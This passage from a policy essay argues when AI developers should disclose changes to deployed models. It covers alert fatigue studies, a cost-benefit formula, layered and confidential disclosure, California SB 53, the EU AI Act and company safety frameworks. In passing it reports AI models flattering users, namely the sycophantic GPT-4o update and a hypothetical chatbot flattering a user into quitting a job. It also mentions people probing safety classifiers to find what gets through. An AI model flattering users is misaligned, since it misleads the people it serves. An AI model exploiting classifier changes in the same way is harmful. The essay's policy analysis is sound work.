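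Silence probably also does a smaller harm. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that users who thought a change was reversible got stuck in cycles of trying to fix their companion, while those who chose to end the relationship themselves felt more closure. A plain statement that the company made the change on purpose and won't undo it could spare people weeks of rewriting prompts. Disclosure could also help users who worry about changes that never happened. In *"My Boyfriend is AI"* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, 22% of the discussions about models concerned personality drift within a supposedly stable version. Some of this drift may be real and some may be chance variation between answers, but without a reliable log, neither the users nor anyone advising them can tell which.

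### The case against a low threshold

The costs of silent change seem to be a reason to disclose nearly everything. The argument against doing so has several independent premises: people have limited attention, extra notices make them take the important ones less seriously, details help people get around safeguards, and disclosure exposes trade secrets and delays urgent repairs. The evidence for the first two is much better than for the others.

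Hospitals have studied the limits of attention because their software often interrupts doctors. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) examined records from 112 clinicians in and around New York, who had together received more than 1.2 million reminders about matters such as vaccines and cancer screening. With each additional reminder per visit, a clinician's likelihood of accepting any one of them fell by 30%. It also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated earlier ones about the same patient.

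A rough calculation shows what a 30% fall would mean. Suppose a clinician who gets two reminders per visit accepts 30% of them:

| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Accepted per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 21% | 0.63 |
| 4 | 14.7% | 0.59 |
| 5 | 10.3% | 0.51 |

The third reminder adds almost nothing to the number of reminders accepted, and the fourth reduces it. A trivial fourth reminder therefore displaces a more useful one.

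However, that treats a correlation as a cause. The study compared clinicians with one another, and those who got more reminders may have differed in other ways. Its results were also mixed, since clinicians who received more drug warnings accepted more of the reminders. Ancker and colleagues also cite a systematic review that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

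Ignoring an alert is not always a mistake. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that a doctor may override a warning because it is a duplicate or because she already knows about the exception. A programmer is also right to skip a notice about a chatbot's tone if it doesn't affect her work.

Failing to disclose changes also uses up people's attention. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff reported fatigue even when a useful alert was missing and they had to hunt for the information. One complained of needing six clicks to get one answer. Engineers had a similar problem in spring 2026, when they spent weeks trying to work out what had happened to Claude Code. Some readers of changelogs are programs, and alert fatigue doesn't affect them. Only two of the nine developers offer a log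 that software can read. If more did, a company could have its own system pick out the entries that affect its product.

Cutting the number of alerts can help. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a large hospital whose doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, of which 92% were clinically insignificant. After a redesign cut alerts by 75%, staff accepted them more readily. On those figures, about 4 of the 48 alerts mattered, and if the new system kept all 4, they would make up a third of the remaining 12. But the hospital could identify the insignificant alerts only by reviewing them afterwards, whereas a developer would have to guess in advance which changes are insignificant.

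A minor notice can weaken an important one even when people read both. *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) reports six experiments on this effect with 3,059 Americans. In one, half the participants heard a real 78-second advertisement for an antidepressant. The others heard the same advertisement without three minor side effects, which made it three seconds shorter. Those who heard the full version rated the drug's side effects as less severe overall. They also remembered more of the serious side effects, so they had not stopped listening.

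This seems to happen because people average the severity of side effects when they should add it up. If someone rates two serious side effects at 9 and 8 out of 10, the average is 8.5. Adding a headache and a dry mouth, rated 3 and 2, makes the drug slightly worse but lowers the average to 5.5. A release note could have the same effect by listing a new policy on suicidal users beside a change in font size. Readers would take the important fact less seriously even though they had found it, whereas in *TSC* the Supreme Court feared that an avalanche of trivia would keep investors from finding it at all.

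The effect was reliable but small, averaging 0.285 standard deviations across the experiments. If one person saw only the serious side effects and another saw the full list, the first would give the higher severity rating about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The effect disappeared when Sivanathan and Kakkar kept the full list but printed the serious side effects in large, bold, red type, so the remedy may be to design the list better rather than shorten it.

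The premise about safeguards is plausible, but it rests more on developers' explanations, such as Anthropic's statement that users probe a visible safeguard, than on measurement. Disclosing the date of a change creates very little danger compared with disclosing a classifier's exact rules. People who want forbidden answers can find out whether a classifier has changed by sending requests, and they have more patience for this than ordinary customers do. A notice that the classifier changed on 6 August and now lets through more questions about lab results would tell them little that they couldn't learn from an afternoon of testing.

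The sentence about lab results is the hard part, though, because the clinic needs it and an attacker could learn from it which disguise to try. The clinic's need outweighs that risk for most topics, but for the few that could lead to mass casualties, a developer might reasonably publish only the date and general subject of the change.

A company can disclose how a model's behavior changed without revealing how it made the change, which answers much of the objection about trade secrets. The company may have spent millions working out how to weight its reward signals, and a rival would want to know those weights. Publishing how often the new version refuses medical questions doesn't reveal them. Outsiders can also check that a model is unchanged without learning anything about it. The host Replicate labels each version with a content hash, a short code that software calculates from the model's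 files. Anyone who records the code can later confirm that Replicate is serving an identical copy, and the code can't be turned back into the model.

Some secrets, however, are exactly what users want to know. A developer that quietly sends difficult questions to a cheaper model has a commercial reason to hide this, but its customers have an equally good reason to want to know. Information isn't a trade secret worth protecting just because disclosing it would embarrass the company or help a customer negotiate.

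Any rule that required a finished notice before a change would delay urgent fixes, which is a serious objection. OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt late on a Sunday night to curb the model's flattery, and taking another day to draft a notice would have left more people with bad advice. In clinical trials, sponsors can make urgent changes first and report them within days. Gerding (2024), in *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents*, explained for the SEC's staff that under US securities rules, a company may know a cyberattack is material before it knows the impact. The company should then report the attack, say that it hasn't yet determined the impact, and amend the report later. An AI developer could write a similar first notice in two sentences, but it would still have to write the amendment.

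### When a notice is worth its cost

The argument comes down to whether a particular notice does more good than harm. A developer should disclose a change when

N × p × L > C + N × a + D.

N is the number of people who see the notice, p is the chance that each of them acts differently because of it, and L is the average loss such a person avoids. The costs are C for preparing the notice, a for each reader's time, and D for the harm done when readers pay less attention to other notices.

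In one hypothetical change, a chatbot starts answering in paragraphs instead of bullet points. In another, it starts suggesting a schedule to people who want to stop taking an antidepressant, instead of sending them to a doctor. If a notice takes five seconds to read and a reader's time is worth $18 an hour, each reading costs 2.5 cents.

| | Paragraphs, by pop-up to all users | Paragraphs, by log entry | Antidepressants, by notice to those who ask |
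|---|---|---|---|
| Readers (N) | 10 million | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance of acting differently (p) | 0.01% | 2% | 1% |
| Loss avoided by each (L) | $2 | $100 | $500 |
| Total benefit | $2,000 | $4,000 | $500,000 |
| Preparation (C) | $500 | $100 | $20,000 |
| Readers' time (N × a) | $250,000 | $50 | $2,500 |

The pop-up about paragraphs would waste $250,000 worth of other people's time. The log entry about the same change is worth writing because its few readers are mostly programmers, some of whom have software that expects bullet points. So it may be a mistake to decide whether a change is material without considering what kind of notice it would trigger.

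The antidepressant notice passes easily. It would be worthwhile even if only one reader in about 2,200 checked the schedule with a pharmacist or doctor, so the figures don't need to be exact. The notice costs more to prepare because the developer has to test what the new version recommends, but a developer that made this change should do that anyway.

The table leaves out D, which could be the largest cost. If the pop-up about paragraphs made people 30% less likely to act on the antidepressant notice, the loss would be 30% of $500,000, or $150,000. The 30% comes from clinicians' responses to reminders, and there is no particular reason to expect the same figure for people using a chatbot at home.

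Nobody can yet estimate p confidently either. The nearest evidence comes from warnings that appear during a conversation. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a tool that points out risks to people as they use chatbots, and recommends putting consequential concerns first and avoiding repetition. But every participant spent a week without visible warnings before seeing them, so other changes over time could explain the results. The study was also too short to show whether people would keep paying attention once the novelty wore off. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026) reports that most quantitative studies find people dismiss security and privacy notices more often than is desirable.

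L is hard to estimate for any harm that isn't financial. A user whom a chatbot has flattered into leaving a decent job may never know what she lost. L can also be negative, for example if a notice about a small change in medical answers frightens people away from a tool that was helping them. And a developer that relied on the formula alone would always ignore a citizen who would do nothing differently but thinks she is entitled to know how a company with hundreds of millions of users has altered its answers on abortion, because her claim doesn't depend on avoiding a loss.

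The developer also has little incentive to apply the formula honestly, because it pays C itself while its users bear most of the loss. In the example, a company that counted only its own costs would save $20,000 by staying silent and leave its users half a million dollars worse off. This is a reason for someone else to set the threshold, or at least for a rule that resolves doubts in favour of disclosure.

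### Layered disclosure

The two rows of costs for the change to paragraphs suggest a layered system, in which the developer records every change in a complete, searchable log and puts the few material ones in a short list that people will read. Gerding recommended something similar for cyberattacks. The SEC had created a heading for material incidents, Item 1.05, but some companies had started using it for minor ones. He asked them to report minor incidents under another heading, Item 8.01, to avoid "dilut[ing] the value" of warnings about material ones.

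Short disclosure lists have been tried longest in American drug advertising. In 2017 a study by officials at the FDA and the research firm RTI International tested television advertisements that listed only risks that were serious or that a patient could act on. The shorter list, combined with a statement that it was incomplete, improved viewers' recall of the risks (Mezher, 2017, *FDA Officials Study Alternative Approach to Presenting Risk Info*). The FDA then considered allowing such advertisements, with wording like "This is not a full list of risks and side effects", according to the regulatory affairs society RAPS (2017). But viewers of the shorter list said they didn't have enough information (Pink Sheet, 2017, *TV Drug Ads*).

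Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the FDA's study flawed and too narrow. It wanted advertisers to keep disclosing every risk that the rules already required and to make the serious ones more prominent. The experiment with red type supports this approach, but it used only a handful of side effects. A year of changes to ChatGPT might run to hundreds of entries, and red type would not make a list that long readable. A short list that links to the full log seems the best compromise, as long as it is clearly labeled as incomplete.

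The FDA may be moving away from layered disclosure. It plans to abolish adequate provision, the rule that lets broadcast drug advertisements state the major risks and direct viewers elsewhere for the rest. Experts interviewed in RAPS's *Experts* thought the cost of presenting a drug's full safety profile on air could amount to a ban on such advertisements, and that the advertisements might become harder to understand. A chatbot company has less excuse than a broadcaster for leaving things out, since its users can reach the change log in one click.

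Even in hospitals, there is little evidence that sorting alerts into tiers works over the long term. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* found that only single-site studies had shown tiered alert systems to be feasible.

Layering disclosure into a short list and a longer log mostly solves the problem of readers' limited attention, since nobody has to read the log. It does little to prevent evasion or protect trade secrets, because attackers and competitors are among the people most willing to read the whole log. Someone must also still decide which changes go on the short list. If the developer decides, the update that made GPT-4o flatter users might well have appeared only in the log, described as a better use of feedback. The log would at least have let an outsider show later that the update belonged on the short list.

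### Delayed and confidential disclosure

A developer could instead publish the details after a delay. This suits urgent fixes. It also suits a safeguard with a flaw, because the developer can close the flaw before attackers read about it. A delay is less useful for a safeguard whose rules will stay the same for years, since the details will help attackers just as much later. A trade secret may also stay valuable for longer than any reasonable delay.

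During a delay, people keep relying on the old description. If the antidepressant notice is worth $500,000 for the people who ask in one month, a three-month delay costs about $1.5 million and means 300,000 people are not told to check the schedule. Delay therefore makes sense for technical details but rarely for the fact that the model has changed. Any delay also needs a fixed end date, because without one the disclosure will tend not to happen at all, particularly if the change turned out badly.

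Confidential disclosure to a regulator or an independent auditor best answers the objections about evasion and trade secrets. The recipient can compare the classifier's actual rules with the company's public statements, and users have nothing extra to read. But officials have to read the disclosures instead, and they can be overwhelmed too, as the EU's bank supervisors were by notices of changes to lending models. Confidential disclosure also doesn't help the clinic, which can't retest a product in response to a report it never sees, or users who might have objected to the change. A regulator with expertise in bioweapons may have no view on whether a chatbot should be colder to lonely people.

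A developer could publish a brief entry at once ("biology screen retrained, 6 August; some refusals will change") and give the regulator the rest in a confidential report. It could also publish a hash of that report on the same day. A court or journalist who obtained the report two years later could recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had not rewritten the report since. The hash would not reveal whether the report had been vague or wrong from the start.

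## Thresholds in current AI law and company policy, and who applies them

Several AI laws impose duties on developers that "substantially modify" a model or system. The laws don't share a definition of the phrase, and California's law on the largest models leaves the definition to the companies. Most of these laws are about dangerous capabilities or training data, so they may not cover a change in what a model tells people.

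A hypothetical change shows where the gaps are. A chatbot has been giving both sides of disputes about immigration and taxes. An engineer then adds two sentences to its system prompt, and it starts telling users which side has the better case. The weights stay the same. The change is clearly value-relevant, and citizens would have a strong claim to hear about it. Something similar happened in May 2025, when an unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt dictated a response on a political topic.

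### State laws in the US

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model".

The legislature did not define "substantially modified", but it required large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework describing how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a report. If a developer makes a "material modification" to the framework itself, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that the law does not define "material modification" either.

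The law is meant to address catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A large developer's report has to summarise its assessments of that risk, so the most natural reading is that a modification is substantial if it could change those assessments. On that reading, the political prompt is almost certainly not a substantial modification.

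Even a developer that filed a report about the prompt could leave out the important part, the new political instructions. The law requires the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, any general restrictions and a way to contact the developer, along with the risk summaries. The instructions don't clearly belong under any of these.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, had a wider trigger. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it defined a "post-training modification" as a change to a model's capabilities by any means, including giving it new tools, removing its safeguards or building it into other software. This would have covered many modifications that leave the weights alone, but only if they changed the model's capabilities. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

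While SB 53 was still before the legislature, *More on SB 53* criticized the bill for not specifying whose modifications would trigger the disclosure duty. If a stranger downloads an openly released model and retrains it, the original developer may never find out. *More on SB 53* proposed adding a sentence to exempt developers from responsibility for other people's changes. The final law has no such sentence, but it ties the duty to a frontier developer "deploying" the modified version, which probably excludes most strangers' changes.

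California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data, and to do so again before each substantial modification. The law defines a substantial modification as a new version, release or other update that "materially changes its functionality or performance". The definition covers a system or service as well as a model, so a new system prompt could qualify, at least if "functionality" includes how a chatbot answers political questions. But the developer would have to describe only its training data, which a new system prompt doesn't change.

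New York's RAISE Act originally differed more from California's SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists transparency reports among the duties that only California imposed. The governor then signed New York's law on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to SB 53. One remaining difference is the deadline for reporting incidents. New York allows 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, while California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. In both states the deadline runs from an incident rather than a change, so a political prompt that injures nobody would not trigger it. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026, which mainly adds a requirement for outside audits.

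### The EU's definitions

The EU AI Act defines substantial modification much more fully, but applies the definition mainly to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. A later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

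The provider of the hiring software might document at the start that it will retrain the software every quarter on recent applications, and state how much its accuracy may change. For a system that keeps learning after its release, these planned changes are not substantial modifications. If the provider later offers the software to companies choosing which staff to dismiss, the intended purpose has changed and the provider must assess the system again.

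The exemption gives providers a reason to plan changes in advance and document them. But a large change can avoid reassessment if the provider foresaw it, even though a smaller unforeseen change would not. Ferrario and Hatherley consider the Act's threshold too coarse for users, because many permitted changes, such as retraining that shifts performance for one group of patients, still affect how much people should rely on a system.

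A general chatbot is not usually high-risk, so the political prompt would fall outside this definition. However, the Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to influence how people vote. If the engineer added the two sentences to swing a referendum, the chatbot's intended purpose would arguably have changed, and the Act's strictest duties could apply. The same sentences would not have this effect if the developer only wanted more direct answers, but it would be difficult to prove which the developer intended.

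General-purpose models have separate rules. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate how much computing power the original took, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model that poses systemic risk (a risk of severe, large-scale harm), or a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

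For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, the limit is 2 × 10²⁴. That is roughly 1.5 million times the compute needed to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on 6,000 short examples, and such fine-tuning can be enough to make the model misaligned. Changing a system prompt uses no training compute, so it doesn't count towards the limit. The Commission wanted to spare small companies a large developer's paperwork, not to measure changes in behaviour. The limit doesn't apply to the original developer, since the Commission treats its further training as part of the same model's lifecycle.

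Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk. The report explains why they consider the risks acceptable, and they must update it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been "materially undermined". The Code's examples include a serious incident, a material change in how people use the model, and a material change in the model's propensities (what it tends to do, as distinct from what it can do).

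The political prompt changes a propensity, but it would trigger an update only if it undermined the case for accepting a systemic risk. The relevant risk is harmful manipulation, which covers election interference and similar campaigns. A covert attempt to influence voters might qualify, but franker answers probably would not. Either way, the full report goes to the AI Office, so the chatbot's users might never hear about it.

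| Rule | What sets it off | Would the political prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Substantial modification of a frontier model, with large developers describing where the line is | Almost certainly not |
| California AB 2013 | Material change in a system's functionality or performance | Possibly, but the developer would only disclose its training data |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new intended purpose | No, unless the purpose is to influence votes |
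| Commission guidelines | A modification using over a third of the original training compute | No |
| EU Code of Practice | The reasons for accepting a systemic risk no longer hold | Probably not |

The FTC's proposal on undisclosed ideological objectives, though not a law about AI models, is the measure most likely to cover prompts, because it could apply whether a developer pursued those objectives through weights or prompts.

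### How companies define a substantial modification

SB 53 leaves the threshold to large developers, so their frameworks should state it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives the clearest threshold. A new version of a released model needs another full assessment of dangerous capabilities if it has meaningful new abilities or materially better performance, and if Google also believes the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable.

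If a retrained Gemini model became much better at geometry but no better at helping anyone make a weapon, it would meet the first condition but not the second, so Google would not need to repeat the full assessment. Google compares the model with the last version it fully assessed, which is sensible because several small improvements in a row would count together.

Google runs this check after a round of further training, using factors such as the model's size, the types of data it handles and its benchmark scores. An edit to a system prompt would not normally trigger the check. The check also would not detect a change in a retrained model's position on a political dispute if the model's abilities stayed the same.

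OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't define "substantially modified", although the company wrote it partly to comply with SB 53. The nearest equivalent is a list of reasons for updating the reports OpenAI prepares under the EU Code. OpenAI will update a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting a model's risks has been materially undermined, for example because further training changed the model's capabilities. OpenAI could argue that the list also shows what "substantially modified" means under SB 53, but the framework presents the list as applying to models subject to the EU Act.

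OpenAI will also decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer. The exception for unchanged capabilities would probably have covered the GPT-4o update that made the model more sycophantic, because it changed the model's manner much more than its capabilities. The EU Code's wording is broader here because it includes propensities as well as capabilities.

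xAI (2026) lists very similar occasions for running smaller tests, including the release of an updated model, a serious incident and new integrations that materially increase risk. Its framework gets somewhat closer to values than Google's or OpenAI's. It treats sycophancy as a propensity worth measuring and includes system prompts among its safeguards, so an edit that weakened Grok's refusals could be relevant to the risk assessment. But xAI only commits to saying that it "may" run these tests, and a political edit would still have to affect one of the risks it tracks.

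Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* focuses on catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Anthropic's proposal for a US federal law would have developers update their system cards if they "substantially modify" a model, but its summary doesn't explain what would count.

These frameworks are reasonable for deciding when to repeat tests for bioweapons or hacking, but they are poor thresholds for value-relevant changes. A developer could reverse its model's answers to every political question without increasing the dangers the frameworks measure. Companies that want to disclose such changes have to rely on their other promises.

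### Promises and logs

OpenAI's May 2025 promise to communicate about updates to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not", is much broader than anything in its legal framework. OpenAI also admitted that its earlier release notes contained too little information, and promised to explain the known limitations of incremental updates, as it does for major launches. The promise covers updates to "the models in ChatGPT". OpenAI would have a weak argument that this excludes system prompt edits, since it used one to curb the flattery and presented that edit as part of fixing the model's behaviour.

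OpenAI's record since then is mixed. It came first in Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard and has logged changes as slight as a revised passage in the Model Spec, but its router test in autumn 2025 switched models and told users only if they asked. It is hard to judge from OpenAI's release notes whether it has announced every subtle update, because a missing entry looks the same as a week without changes. Outside tests that detect model changes could help, but most work through the API, not ChatGPT.

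Publishing the system prompt avoids much of this difficulty. Anthropic publishes dated copies of the main prompts for its Claude apps, and xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after the "white genocide" incident. If the imaginary developer did the same, anyone could compare Monday's prompt with Tuesday's and find the two new sentences, and nobody would have to decide whether they were material. A published prompt may still be incomplete. The developer might insert other instructions for some users or topics, and companies that build on the model through the API write their own prompts.

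Developers also log changes to their policies. Anthropic keeps a dated list of revisions to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary policy on extreme risks. In the entry for 14 May 2025, the company explains that it amended a footnote to exclude certain insiders from the threats that one of its security standards covers. The amendment was worth logging because it narrowed a commitment, and the entry gives a good level of detail. The same format would suit changes to a system prompt or a behaviour specification.

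### Fixed rules and open standards

The Commission's limit of one third is a fixed rule, whereas "substantially modified" is an open standard. Companies and regulators can work out in advance which side of a fixed rule a company will be on, but the company can also plan around it. A firm could avoid becoming a provider by stopping training at 32% of the original compute, even if its model ended up behaving less like the original than another firm's did at 34%.

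An open standard is harder to evade and can cover kinds of change that nobody foresaw. But someone has to interpret it for every change, which takes time, and honest people may disagree. It also favours whoever interprets it.

The staff time required depends on how many changes there are. Suppose a developer makes 400 changes a year and two employees each spend five hours discussing every change. That takes 4,000 hours, or about two full-time jobs. If a fixed list settles 370 of the changes in ten minutes each, and they discuss only the other 30, the total falls to about 360 hours. Rules are therefore most useful for frequent, similar changes, such as edits to a system prompt, and standards for rare and unusual ones. The time saved is worthwhile only if the list rarely puts an important change among the 370.

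SB 53 has an unusual arrangement in which the legislature set the standard and each large developer is supposed to make it more definite in its framework. This could work well, because a developer knows its own models and can revise its test as they change. But a developer can also write its framework in vague language and decide later what it means.

In an early dispute over SB 53, a watchdog group alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated the law when it released its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI believed that it had complied. It said a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety policy. The state's lawyers would not confirm or deny whether they were investigating.

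The dispute was about safeguards, but a similar one could arise over whether a model had changed enough to meet a threshold. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. Similarly, if a developer's own test for a substantial modification is unclear, the developer should have to disclose the change. This would give it a reason to write a clear test.

### The case for proportional oversight

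*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes sorting updates into broad types. It draws on research by The Future Society, a nonprofit. In 2024, it notes, leading developers released only a handful of new foundation models but made hundreds of updates to models that other businesses already depended on. Aircraft and medical devices need new tests after a substantial modification, and the article argues that AI models should too. It also argues that businesses will adopt AI more readily if they can trust that updates won't break their products.

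The researchers examined 143 changelogs that Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI had published between October 2023 and January 2025. They judged that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, through new features, greater capabilities or wider deployment. Only 4.8% focused on safety and security. Compared with the original releases, the updated models' accuracy was higher by an average of 10.2% on graduate-level questions and 32.3% on mathematical reasoning.

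The article recommends comprehensive risk assessments for updates that expand a model's capabilities, add features or bring it to new platforms. Under its proposal, minor performance improvements and updates to developer tools could get a simplified assessment or none, and regulators should encourage safety improvements. The article also calls for clear thresholds, standard documentation for all model changes, and monitoring of how updates affect behaviour over time.

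The principle is sound and resembles the tiers in clinical trials, but the top tier may be too large. If 61.1% of the 143 updates belonged in it, five developers would have needed about 87 comprehensive assessments in 16 months, or roughly one per developer each month. The article's examples for this tier include the launch of the Gemini app on iPhones. Launching an app can give many more people access to a model without changing how it answers them.

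The bottom tier is more worrying. The researchers could study only changes that companies had announced. Developers usually describe an update by its purpose, which would have made the GPT-4o update that led the model to flatter users look minor. The political prompt adds no capability, feature or platform, so it might also escape a full assessment. Even a safety improvement, such as a stricter medical filter, can matter a great deal to people whose questions it blocks.

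The article acknowledges this difficulty, noting that changes must be defined and measured correctly so that a large jump in capability doesn't escape review. The behaviour monitoring it calls for would help most with value-relevant changes, provided that the results could move an update into a higher tier. An update's announced purpose would then determine only its provisional tier.

### Who classifies and who checks

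Almost any workable system has to let the developer make the first classification, because the developer knows what it changed, can run tests before release, and may make several changes in a week. But disclosure can embarrass the developer, so it will be tempted to see its own updates as minor. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a staff member of the research organisation GovAI, criticises Google's framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability. For example, the framework does not specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

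Someone outside the company therefore has to be able to check its decisions, including decisions not to disclose. This is difficult at present because developers may leave no explanation for changes that fall below the threshold. One remedy is to make them record why they considered each change immaterial. Ferrario and Hatherley would require such a record for updates that providers decide not to disclose, and UK trial sponsors already have to document how they classify their amendments.

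For the political prompt, the record might state that the developer added two sentences on 13 October and tested both versions on 1,000 political questions. It might show that the share of answers favouring one side rose from 6% to 31%, and that the developer judged the change immaterial because the answers were no less accurate, and a named manager approved it. An auditor could fairly object that accuracy was the wrong test, but would probably not know about the decision without the record.

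An auditor would need to read only a sample of the records. Suppose a developer classifies 380 changes a year as immaterial and is wrong about eight of them. If the auditor picks 40 at random, the sample has about a 59% chance of including at least one of the eight. The auditor could do better by choosing changes that staff disagreed about or outsiders had noticed. Even random checks would make careless classification risky, as long as finding one mistake led the auditor to check more records.

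*More on SB 53* warned that the bill's whistleblower rules would create a paper trail for lawyers suing the company, and that companies would respond with careful box-checking. Records of employees' reasons might have the same effect, since an employee who knows that a court may read her reasons has an incentive to write only "no material impact expected." A rule could require the test results along with the reasons, because results are harder to reduce to a stock phrase.

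SB 53 offers a useful precedent for keeping some information private. A developer that redacts a published document to protect trade secrets, security or public safety must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A developer could treat its records of immaterial changes similarly.

Auditors have conflicts of interest too, especially if the developer chooses and pays them. They also need a standard to audit against. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own definition of a substantial modification, but if that definition covers only dangerous capabilities, even a perfect audit would miss the political prompt.

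According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators dropped a proposed requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A developer with revenue of $10 billion a quarter takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. Legislators also removed the attorney general's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. The state's technology department will instead recommend updates each year to definitions such as "frontier model", but "substantially modified" is not among the definitions it will review. Illinois, by contrast, will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

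Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) found that SB 53 has no dedicated regulator and no requirement to monitor models for drift. Unlike an auditor, a regulator could compare several companies' classifications and order a developer to disclose a change. It could also publish its decisions, which would make an open standard clearer with each case. However, regulators are slower than developers, and too many notices can overwhelm them.

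Giving a regulator the final decision is least attractive for political questions. A government that decides which changes to a chatbot's political answers are material could use that power to punish answers it dislikes. A safer law would require developers to publish every change to a chatbot's instructions on political topics, whichever side the change favours, and let the public judge how important it is. The regulator would then only have to check that the published prompt was the one in use.
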